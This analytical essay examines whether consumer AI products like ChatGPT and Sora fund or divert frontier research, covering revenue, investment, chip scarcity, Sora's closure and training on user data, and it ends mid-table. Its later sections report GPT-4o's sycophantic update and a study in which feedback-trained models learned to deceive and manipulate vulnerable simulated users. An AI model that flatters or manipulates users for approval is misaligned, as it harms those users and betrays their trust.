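Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a mistake. An unprofitable model still demonstrates progress, they reply, which attracts customers and helps the laboratory raise money to train the next one. Some of the research behind GPT-5 will also be useful for its successors. They compare OpenAI with Uber, which ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. (Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company reviewed the analysis.)

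The 40% figure is weaker evidence against products than it may seem. The $5 billion was research spending, and a laboratory aiming at AGI would have spent much of it anyway. If selling the resulting model recovers $2 billion, the laboratory has more money for research than if it had kept the model to itself. But staff, marketing and offices used up nearly all of that $2 billion, so the case for products depends mostly on the argument that they help laboratories raise money.

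### Money from investors

Investors have supplied far more money than any surplus from revenue. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. The round was 22 times the $5.57 billion that remained from 2025 revenue after cost of revenue, and more than six times what the company spent on research that year. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank anchored the round, Microsoft took part, and individuals invested more than $3 billion through their banks.

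OpenAI's announcement centred on ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, along with revenue of $2 billion a month, more than 40% of which came from businesses. OpenAI also argued that the free and cheap versions help to sell the expensive ones, because people who use ChatGPT at home want it at work, making consumer scale "the front door for enterprise usage". This is plausible, and if true, revenue by customer type understates what the consumer product contributes. But OpenAI gave no figure for how many business customers arrive that way.

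The $122 billion was "committed capital", and not all of it was cash. Amazon committed $50 billion, but $35 billion of that reportedly depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching AGI by the end of 2028, according to The Stack's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI probably would not have brought in the same money in the early years without ChatGPT. Sacra puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a whole year) at $36 million in 2021 and $2 billion in 2023. ChatGPT accounts for much of the increase. The *New York Times* story in DT Next credits the chatbot's popularity with giving Altman the leverage to attract top researchers and billions of dollars in investment. OpenAI had no other product in 2023 that could obviously have done this, and its coding tools for the command line and the cloud came two years later.

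The answer was less clear by 2026, because Anthropic was raising similar sums without a mass consumer product. It closed a $30 billion round in February and a $65 billion round in May, at a valuation of $965 billion, and raised $81 billion more in November by selling shares to the public. Anthropic had raised far less before it had a product. Its first round, in May 2021, brought in $124 million from backers such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, which was a lot for a new research company but would not cover a week of its computing today. So investors seem to require large and growing sales before they will fund research at this scale, but they don't seem to mind much whether the customers are consumers or businesses.

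Anthropic is an imperfect comparison. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes ChatGPT as having created the market for generative AI, and Anthropic may have raised its billions partly because OpenAI had already shown investors what a chatbot could do. If so, ChatGPT helped fund research at rival laboratories as well as at OpenAI. It could only do that once, though, so a new consumer app in 2026 can't have the same effect.

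Several of the largest investors also want OpenAI as a customer. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia supply the chips and data centres that OpenAI uses, and when Amazon agreed to invest, OpenAI agreed to buy $100 billion more of its cloud services over eight years. Such companies might invest in any laboratory that promised to become a big enough customer. ChatGPT also helps attract this investment, because serving a billion users takes a great many chips.

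Investors can stop funding a company when its sales disappoint. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect at least $70 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). At the end of November it had about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. The company was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, reports that it had cut its fundraising target from about $30 billion to $20 billion. In early December Forlini wrote that it was struggling to raise even that, and suggested slower growth as one possible reason. Investors may also have become nervous about AI companies in general.

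A writer for Infobae argues that investors fund the AI industry more for its growth than for its level of sales. If so, a product with large but flat revenue would lose much of its value to research, even if it still produced the same surplus. But OpenAI is in no immediate danger of having to cut its research. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for nearly three years at the $45 billion it expected to burn in 2026.

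Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* story, attributes much of the slowdown to the lukewarm reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged in September after OpenAI released GPT-6, which people liked. In both cases the quality of the model seems to have affected sales, so the product depended on research at least as much as it funded research.

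### Which products bring in the money

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026. Only about 100 million users, or 8.5%, pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The share was a little under 6% in March, judging by the figures in OpenAI's funding announcement.

In November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the most recent breakdown of the company's revenue. According to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, she said that businesses and consumers now each supply half. She added that consumer sales had grown by 20% since the previous quarter and business sales had doubled. These figures are consistent. If business revenue doubled to $5 billion, it accounted for about $2.5 billion of the quarter's $3.3 billion increase in total revenue, or about three-quarters.

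| Source of OpenAI's revenue | Latest figure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ChatGPT subscriptions | A little under $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Just under half |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | $1 billion a year in August 2026; $3 billion a year at the rate of one day in November | 2% to 6% |
| Businesses, including developers | About $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About half |

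The subscription figure assumes that Friar counts advertising as consumer revenue. It works out at about $16 a month for each subscriber, which is believable given that the cheapest plan costs $8 in the United States and the standard one $20. The business half includes licences for office workers, coding tools and developer access, which programmers pay for to use OpenAI's models in their own software. OpenAI doesn't publish how much each contributes. Altman reported in early 2026 that developer access had added more than $1 billion of annualised revenue in a month, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* notes that this is growth, not a total.

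A $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription also covers better models, image generation, voice conversations and many other features, so nobody can say how much of the fee a particular feature earned. Defenders of a feature may be right that it sells subscriptions, but they can't confirm this from published figures.

Advertising is the main attempt to earn money from the other nine-tenths of users. Altman once called it a "last resort", but OpenAI introduced it in 2026 for free users and those on the cheapest plan, and it reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by August. After Cyber Monday in late November, Friar announced a rate of $3 billion, but warned that she was extrapolating from a single day and that reaching that rate steadily would take a while. Even $3 billion a year is less than the roughly $4 billion that free users cost in 2025, when there were fewer of them. So far, advertising reduces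 the cost of the free version but leaves nothing for research. That could change, since Sevilla and colleagues estimated that ads might bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users.

The argument that products fund research is therefore strong for paid ChatGPT and at least as strong for the business tools, which supply half the revenue and most of the recent growth. It is weaker for the free version, which costs more than it earns. The free version can help fund research only by attracting subscribers, business customers and investors, and it does appear to have attracted investors, at least.

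There is hardly any case that Sora pays for research. When Sevilla and colleagues considered including it in their GPT-5 calculation, they judged it "likely a rounding error for revenues". The app had about 9 million downloads by December 2025, one for every hundred weekly users of ChatGPT. If each download had led to $10 of spending, which is surely far too generous, Sora would have earned $90 million, or 0.7% of OpenAI's revenue for the year. Epoch AI estimates that it cost considerably more than that to run. Sora's position at the top of Apple's chart may have impressed some investors in the autumn of 2025, but when OpenAI announced the following March that it had raised $122 billion, it praised ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer business, and did not mention Sora.

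## How much computing power and staff time do consumer products take?

Sora earned OpenAI almost nothing, so other products or investors had to cover the cost of its chips and engineers. Products that earn more also use chips that researchers want, but their revenue can pay for additional ones. Their effect on research therefore depends on how quickly a laboratory can use that revenue to get more chips.

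### Can a laboratory buy more chips?

If a laboratory can rent any number of chips at $2 an hour, a product that earns $3 for every chip-hour it uses increases the computing power available for research (the numbers are invented). The product covers the rent on its own chips and leaves $1, which rents another half a chip-hour for research. But if the laboratory can't get any more chips for 18 months, every chip-hour the product uses is taken from research, and its profits can't add computing power until new chips arrive. A product that earns nothing reduces research in both cases, because the laboratory could have used its chips, or the money for them, for experiments.

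Anthropic's prospectus suggests that supply is close to fixed in the short run. According to a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, the company runs its chips as one shared pool, orders most of them 12 to 18 months ahead and has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Customers would therefore use any chips that researchers gave up, and presumably vice versa. Some orders take much longer to arrive. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune article, reports that Anthropic has reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that will become available only between 2028 and 2031.

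Laboratories also can't easily give chips back. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, about 80% of it in commitments it can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the chips. A company with contracts like these saves little money by closing an unpopular app, but it can use the app's chips for other work. More chips can be hard to get even for a company that has the money to order them. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly regard it as a competitor.

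At one of the data centres that Anthropic uses, serving customers left fewer chips for research during the day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million Amazon chips at a site called Project Rainier. Most of the chips did inference, but in the evenings Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day, when more people were using Claude. This is about the most direct evidence there is of a trade-off between products and research. But the arrangement also gives researchers many chips at night, and Anthropic, which raised little money before it had a product, could hardly have afforded those chips without its daytime customers.

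There is at least one large exception to the long waits. In May 2026 Anthropic leased the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 chips, from SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic mainly wanted to relax the limits on how much paying customers could use Claude. The building and chips already existed, so Anthropic did not have to wait for construction. Musk was probably willing to lease them partly because Colossus 1 mixes different types of chip, which made it poorly suited to training a large model. Serving customers from such a site takes fairly little computing power from research, though smaller experiments could presumably have run there. The deal only moved chips from one laboratory to another and did not add to the world's supply.

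So a laboratory can get more chips early if it pays enough, as Anthropic did when it spent $5 billion on short-notice chips in the third quarter of 2026. It can bear the higher price because its products earn so much for the compute they use. For the first half of the year, in billions of dollars, its revenue minus marketing, divided by the cost of serving customers, was:

(16.29 − 3.17) ÷ 2.38 = 5.5

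After marketing costs, Anthropic brought in $5.50 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Even if the late chips cost twice as much as usual, revenue from a product like that could cover its own chips and many more. The figure is an average, so the next customer may bring in less, and customers pay this much only because earlier research made the models good. But it suggests that Anthropic's paid products take chips from research for about a year and then return several times as many. Sora's revenue could not have covered its chips even at the usual price.

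OpenAI is short of chips too. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman after Sora's closure why OpenAI was giving up on video. Brockman replied that the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for people, and that "we are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things". He added that deciding how to divide the compute was becoming more painful. Brockman was comparing products with each other, not with research. He also has a reason to emphasise the shortage, because OpenAI keeps raising money for data centres. Still, if OpenAI can't supply its top two priorities, it probably can't give chips to a third product without taking them from other work.

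### Sora's decline and closure

Sora looked like a success at first. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, and had about 4 million by Halloween. Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora's videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

By January 2026, downloads of the app had dropped by 45%. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Kotaku quotes, found that the app peaked at about a million daily users and then fell below 500,000.

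In mid-March Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told the whole company, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The *Journal* first reported the speech. Simo said OpenAI had to get productivity right, above all for businesses, and called Anthropic's success with business customers a "wake-up call". Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were already reviewing which projects to scale back. OpenAI's projects the previous year had included Sora, a web browser called Atlas, shopping features in ChatGPT and a hardware device designed with Jony Ive. Altman had compared the approach to betting on a series of start-ups.

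The Decoder reported that OpenAI intended at that point to move video generation into ChatGPT. About a week later, OpenAI dropped that plan too. On 24 March it announced the end of Sora in a short social media post, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The closure covered the app, the website and the access that let other companies build on the model. Disney found out an hour before the public, according to 80 Level. The Disney deal collapsed, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

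OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and concentrate its staff and computing resources. In its statement, the company mentioned growing "compute demand" and said the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the world, now to benefit robotics.

That explanation fits the fixed-supply argument, but OpenAI had other reasons to close the app. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* points out that Sora had drawn complaints from the estates of dead celebrities and exposed the company to copyright claims just as it was preparing to go public. Some employees worried that low-quality videos would damage OpenAI's reputation, according to the *Journal*. The app was also losing users. OpenAI might well have kept Sora if it had been popular and profitable while using the same number of chips, so the closure is weak evidence about how much the app harmed research.

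### How much did Sora cost to run?

Two published estimates of Sora's running costs have a traceable origin, and one is about fifteen times the other.

Forbes made the higher one in November 2025. It started with an estimate by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time. At just under $2 per chip-hour, this comes to about $1.30. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the figure reasonable, and it is close to the $1 that OpenAI was charging developers for such a clip. Forbes then estimated that the app had 4.5 million users and assumed that a quarter of them posted ten videos a day:

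4.5 million × 0.25 × 10 × $1.30 ≈ $14.6 million a day

This would come to more than $5 billion over a year. OpenAI declined to comment on the estimate or share its own numbers, but Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, had posted on 30 October that the economics were "currently completely unsustainable".

The lower estimate comes from the *Journal*'s investigation in the spring of 2026, which reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Sora was "losing roughly a million dollars a day." Spider's Web's *Milion dolarów dziennie w plecy. Tak OpenAI paliło pieniędzmi w piecu* (2026), a Polish account of the investigation, gives a total of about $176 million. This looks like the daily figure multiplied by the 176 days from the launch to the closure announcement, inclusive, rather than a separate estimate.

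The table compares them. The last two rows use a price of $2 per chip-hour and Epoch AI's figure of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's cloud bill in 2025.

| | Forbes | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|
| Daily amount | Nearly $15 million | About $1 million |
| What it measures | Cost of making the videos | Loss, after any revenue |
| Basis | Analysts' cost per clip and an assumed number of clips | One unnamed person |
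| Chips needed around the clock | About 310,000 | About 21,000 |
| Share of OpenAI's cloud bill, at a yearly rate | 33% | 2% |

The Forbes estimate is probably much too high. It is based on 1.1 million people each posting ten videos a day, but the *Journal* found that the app never had many more than a million daily users, including those who posted nothing. Forbes left out videos that people made but didn't post, which would raise the true cost, but they are unlikely to offset such a large overestimate. It would also have been very surprising for OpenAI to give a third of its computing power to an invitation-only app.

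The cost of each clip isn't the main source of the disagreement. At $1.30 a clip, a million dollars a day pays for about 770,000 videos, or between one and two for each of the app's users. That is quite believable, since *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the free allowance at about five videos a day. The estimates may also refer to different times. Forbes was describing the first weeks, when excitement was high, while the *Journal*'s source may have meant the quieter months. Sora could have cost several million dollars a day in October and much less by February.

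If the lower figure is about right, Sora used a meaningful but small part of OpenAI's compute. A research team could have done a great deal with about 21,000 chips, which is between a fifth and a half of the number Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. But at a yearly rate of $365 million, the app's loss was less than 5% of the roughly $8 billion that Epoch AI's even split implies for research compute in 2025. Sora's running costs alone can't have determined whether OpenAI led in research or fell behind.

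Free use of ChatGPT cost roughly $4 billion in 2025, about eleven times Sora's yearly rate, so free chatbot conversations are a much larger concern for chip use than videos. The spending on ChatGPT is easier to justify, since some free users become subscribers and the chatbot's popularity attracts investors. Sora came with the promise of $1 billion from Disney, which would have covered its losses of a million dollars a day for more than two and a half years, but OpenAI closed it anyway. The money may have seemed unimportant to a company about to announce a $122 billion funding round, and Disney would have received shares in return. Still, the decision suggests that OpenAI was shorter of chips and attention than of cash.

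### Training a video model

The running cost excludes the cost of developing the model, which OpenAI hasn't published for any version of Sora. The final training run of Sora Turbo, the 2024 version, would have cost about $2 million to $225 million, based on Epoch AI's range for the computing it used and the chip speed and price from the earlier GPT-4o example. The same calculation gives about $22 million to $112 million for GPT-4o, using a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

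So Sora Turbo's final training run may have used as little as a tenth of the low compute estimate for GPT-4o, or as much as twice the high estimate. Experiments would add to this. Final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so if video was typical, developing Sora Turbo took around ten times as much compute as its final run. Nobody outside the company knows whether video was typical. Sora 2 probably needed more compute than Sora Turbo, but it is impossible to say how much more.

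Denain and Wu give a better estimate for MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02. They estimate that its final training run cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They think this is reasonable because the model's share of MiniMax's final-run compute, about 40%, is close to Hailuo's 32.7% share of revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business.

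A run costing $18 million would be a tiny share of OpenAI's compute spending, but it was about an eighth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute. A video model can therefore take up a much larger share of a small laboratory's chips than of a large one's. Video also brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, which the company would have lost if it had dropped video to concentrate on language models.

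The computing power and staff time that a product takes from research also depend on how much it has in common with the laboratory's main model, which is a more useful predictor than whether the product is frivolous. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the Sora models were on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series and that OpenAI found it very hard to pursue both branches with limited compute. ChatGPT's image generator and voice conversations, by contrast, use the GPT architecture, so OpenAI continued to invest in them. Both are popular with consumers and have no more obvious connection with curing cancer than Sora did. But work on the GPT models benefits all the products that use them, whereas OpenAI had to do most of the work on Sora separately.

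### Staff time and the "code red"

OpenAI's launch credits for Sora list 72 people, a small team for such a large company, though the count doesn't show how scarce their skills were. Spider's Web reports that the team worked largely on its own and that some colleagues questioned why it received so many resources for a product that didn't directly help the main language models. The team belonged to the research department, and managers often moved compute at short notice, so a researcher in the middle of a long experiment could lose chips to a product launch that the company counted as research.

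*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026), a *Financial Times* report from February 2026 based on accounts from ten current and former employees, describes how the teams working on Sora and on DALL-E, an image generator, felt neglected because managers considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". For some months, executives had often refused those who didn't work on language models, or had given them too little to test their ideas properly, and one former senior employee felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

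One report describes Sora as a drain on resources, while another describes it as neglected. Both can be true, because serving videos to the public uses chips even if the researchers improving the model can't get enough of them. Some employees may also have thought Sora received too many resources while its own team thought it received too few. The *Financial Times* report suggests, however, that ChatGPT had the strongest pull on research of any product.

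The pressure to put resources into ChatGPT grew in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve it. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at programming. Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* reports that Altman urged employees to raise ChatGPT's quality even if this delayed other projects. Three months later, Simo told staff that the company was still "very much acting as if it's a code red", although she doubted the value of declaring one for everything.

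How far the code red diverted OpenAI from AGI depends on what the company thought would lead to AGI. The language models behind ChatGPT are also its main attempt at general intelligence, and Brockman told Kantrowitz that he considered it settled that text models would get to AGI. If he is right, improving them quickly diverted little from that goal, whatever the reason for the hurry. But rushing can also harm the models. Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown*, a *Wall Street Journal* story from July 2026, reports that executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December.

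Jerry Tworek's departure shows the disagreement most clearly. Tworek had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to ...". He was interested in continual learning, in which a model learns from new data over time without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power. But people familiar with the dispute also said that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with his scientific approach and thought the existing kind of language model more promising. A laboratory with no products would still have to choose between the two approaches, but ChatGPT may have made the choice easier because Pachocki's also improved the product.

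The *Financial Times* connects two other departures with the same change of strategy, but they are weaker evidence for it. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" job, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left after suggesting that the company's economic research was turning into promotion. Both complaints may well be justified, but they are about how a consumer business affects a research organisation, not about AGI research losing chips or staff to a product.

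Chen, the head of research, rejected the *Financial Times*'s description. He told the newspaper that "long-term, foundational research" accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He also argued that releasing products speeds up research by providing feedback.

Chen's first claim is hard to reconcile with the published figures unless he was using "foundational" very broadly. All research together probably took between 50% and 60% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate and the payments to Microsoft. For long-term research to account for more than half of the total, it would have needed at least five-sixths of the research compute, leaving at most a sixth for everything aimed at the next release. The claim becomes plausible if Chen counts the development of GPT models as foundational,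 but then it doesn't address the problem of researchers who couldn't get chips for anything else.

### Did OpenAI fall behind because of its products?

By August 2026 Altman had admitted "missteps" in product direction and said that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be". He made these remarks in interviews for Heath's TIME cover story, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), and eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) quotes them. Pretraining, the first stage of training, needs a great many chips. Simo had also told staff that OpenAI was behind Anthropic in both research and products.

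This gives critics of side projects some support. Altman also acknowledged that the company had spread itself too thin, according to the Chinese site ifeng, which summarised Heath's article. The *Journal*'s July story lists Sora among the failed projects on which OpenAI spent "precious computing resources". But Altman described product direction and pretraining as two separate failures and didn't blame one for the other. The *Journal* also names distractions unrelated to consumer products, including Meta's attempts to hire away OpenAI's researchers and a worsening relationship with Microsoft. The Sora app's running cost was too small to ruin a pretraining programme by itself, though the experiments, the engineers' time and all the other projects would add to that cost.

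In the same TIME article, Brockman gave almost the opposite diagnosis. He said OpenAI's models had always led on programming benchmarks. According to ifeng's summary of the argument, OpenAI had focused too much on whether its models could solve problems in the laboratory and too little on whether they suited the way programmers work, for example by picking up an interrupted task. On this account, OpenAI did too much research and too little product work. Altman and Brockman could both be right, because a company can neglect pretraining and its customers in the same year. But their disagreement is a reason not to treat Altman's admission as proof that products held the research back.

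### Where the freed chips and people went

Closing a product helps research only if the resources it used go to research. Most reports say that Sora's went to other products. The Decoder, relaying the *Journal*, reports that OpenAI moved the compute to coding, business tools and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The *New York Times* story in DT Next says the company was turning from side projects to coding tools it could sell to businesses. According to ifeng's summary, by the summer OpenAI was moving scarce compute and whole teams to Codex, its coding product.

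Research did gain something when Sora closed. OpenAI cancelled the training of new video models, freeing chips that could go to the GPT series, including a model family code-named Spud, whose initial development had just finished. The Sora researchers turned from making an app to simulating the world for robots, though OpenAI hasn't published how many of them stayed. Peebles later left to co-found a start-up. OpenAI hasn't released figures for how it divided the chips, so research may have received a larger share than the press reports suggest.

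Brockman presented the change as a way of getting to AGI. He argued that OpenAI could see how to improve its text models a great deal, that these models had started to solve unsolved problems in physics, and that the company therefore had to "double down". He also argued that OpenAI now needed to see people use AI for real work in order to develop it further. If he is right about that, moving chips from Sora to Codex helped research even though both are products. But he was defending a decision his own company had just made, and OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to make it even if it had no interest in AGI.

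When chips are scarce, a company's products compete for them with each other as well as with research, and the products that earn the most have the strongest case for getting them. Critics who assume that closing an app would give its chips to research overlook this competition between products. If OpenAI had never launched Sora, ChatGPT or Codex might well have used most of Sora's chips instead. In that case, under the net-effect test, research lost mainly the money those products would have earned with the chips, plus whatever share of the chips the researchers could have obtained.

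OpenAI may not keep its narrow focus for long. Altman and Brockman told Heath about plans for a "personal AGI", and according to ifeng's summary, the company is investing in chips, data centres, wearable devices, robots and brain–computer interfaces to build it. Sora may also return in a form that takes up less of the company's time. In October 2026 OpenAI was discussing whether to give Peebles's start-up, which makes AI video for filmmakers, access to the model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). If the start-up runs Sora on its own chips, OpenAI could earn money from the model without finding the compute or engineers for another app.

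## Does data from users make models more capable?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, defended the company's products partly by arguing that releasing them provides feedback that speeds up research. OpenAI goes further on its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, claiming that people's conversations improve its models' "general capabilities and safety". If so, a laboratory without a popular chatbot lacks useful data that it can't easily buy.

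The published evidence that user data makes models easier and more pleasant to use is fairly good, but the evidence that it gives them new abilities is thin. User data might make a model easier to use by teaching it to give a short answer when asked, for example, whereas a new ability might be solving harder maths problems. The two kinds of improvement overlap a little, since a model that ignores instructions will also fail at long tasks.

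### How a conversation becomes training material

A company needs permission before it can train models on users' data. OpenAI may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out through a privacy portal. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, ChatGPT users can also turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Opting out covers only new conversations. If someone who has opted out later clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. In March 2026 OpenAI also listed Sora among the services covered by this policy.

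Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions with Claude if the user allows it. Under its *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic keeps a user's data for five years if they agree to training and for 30 days if they don't. It does not use deleted conversations for future training.

OpenAI doesn't train on data from the business versions of ChatGPT, or from developers who build on its models, unless those customers opt in. So consumer products have one advantage over business products as a source of data: most of what people type into them is available by default.

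The company then has to work out which answers were good, because training a model to imitate old conversations can make it worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to copy the chatbot's side of real conversations. Its score on a test of general answers halved, from 37.9 to 18.9. Older and weaker models had written some of the copied answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

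Ratings are one way to identify good answers, but few people give them. About one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot receives a heart, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A company can also show two answers side by side and record which one the user prefers. These pairs are slightly easier to learn from, because both answers respond to the same request. In a small experiment by Han and colleagues, a model trained on separate ratings was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on pairs.

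Users' follow-up messages are a much more plentiful signal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used an AI model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations shared with users' consent. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again with a correction or clarification. In another 4.8%, they repeated the request without adding anything, and they praised the answer in only 1.25%. Some products can also record whether the work succeeded. For example, a code editor can check whether a programmer kept the AI's code.

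The company can turn any of these signals into a reward. Typically, engineers train a second model to predict how users will react, use it to score the main model's answers, and adjust the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They can also skip the scoring model and train on pairs of answers, with the one a user corrected as the worse example and a revised answer as the better one.

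### Ratings and flattery

Laboratories trained models on people's preferences before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 OpenAI researchers published InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed instructions far better than the original. Annotators judged the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to give answers that the second model rated highly. OpenAI didn't need a mass consumer product to make the model this much more usable, because the judgements came from annotators following guidelines.

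Three years later OpenAI added ratings from ordinary users to its training process and had to withdraw the resulting model. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing the model as an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

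The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial alone. Users who tried the update before release liked it, and although some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, OpenAI trusted the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

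*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers this feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The sycophancy episode can't settle this disagreement because OpenAI changed several things at once.

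Han and colleagues at Meta ran a better-controlled test. They trained a model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict which answers would receive a heart. They used it to train three versions of Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

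| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means that about 1.28 answers in a thousand received a heart instead of 1. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model maintained its helpfulness and safety, but in their own results helpfulness fell for both versions, by about 4% and 16%. The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from another model and has no natural zero.

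Most visibly, the model became more cheerful. It also began saying goodbye unprompted, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The experiment is good evidence that user ratings can make a chatbot more likeable, but it provides no evidence that they make it more capable.

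A stronger incentive can do more damage. Williams and Carroll (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive simulated users for good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to single them out and behaved properly with everyone else.

### Learning from corrections

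A correction contains far more information than a heart. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a neat way of using it that needs no separate scoring model. They show a model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each word in the answer the user had just received:

signal = log(probability after seeing the user's reply) − log(probability before)

Words in a response that become more likely once the model has seen the user's next message get a positive signal, and training reinforces them. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a whole sentence, and complains. After seeing the complaint, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. If the next message is on another subject, the signal is close to zero and little changes.

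They applied this to 14,000 selected WildChat conversations, all of which contained some sign of feedback. The table shows the scores of the Qwen3-8B model.

| What the test measures | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
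| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

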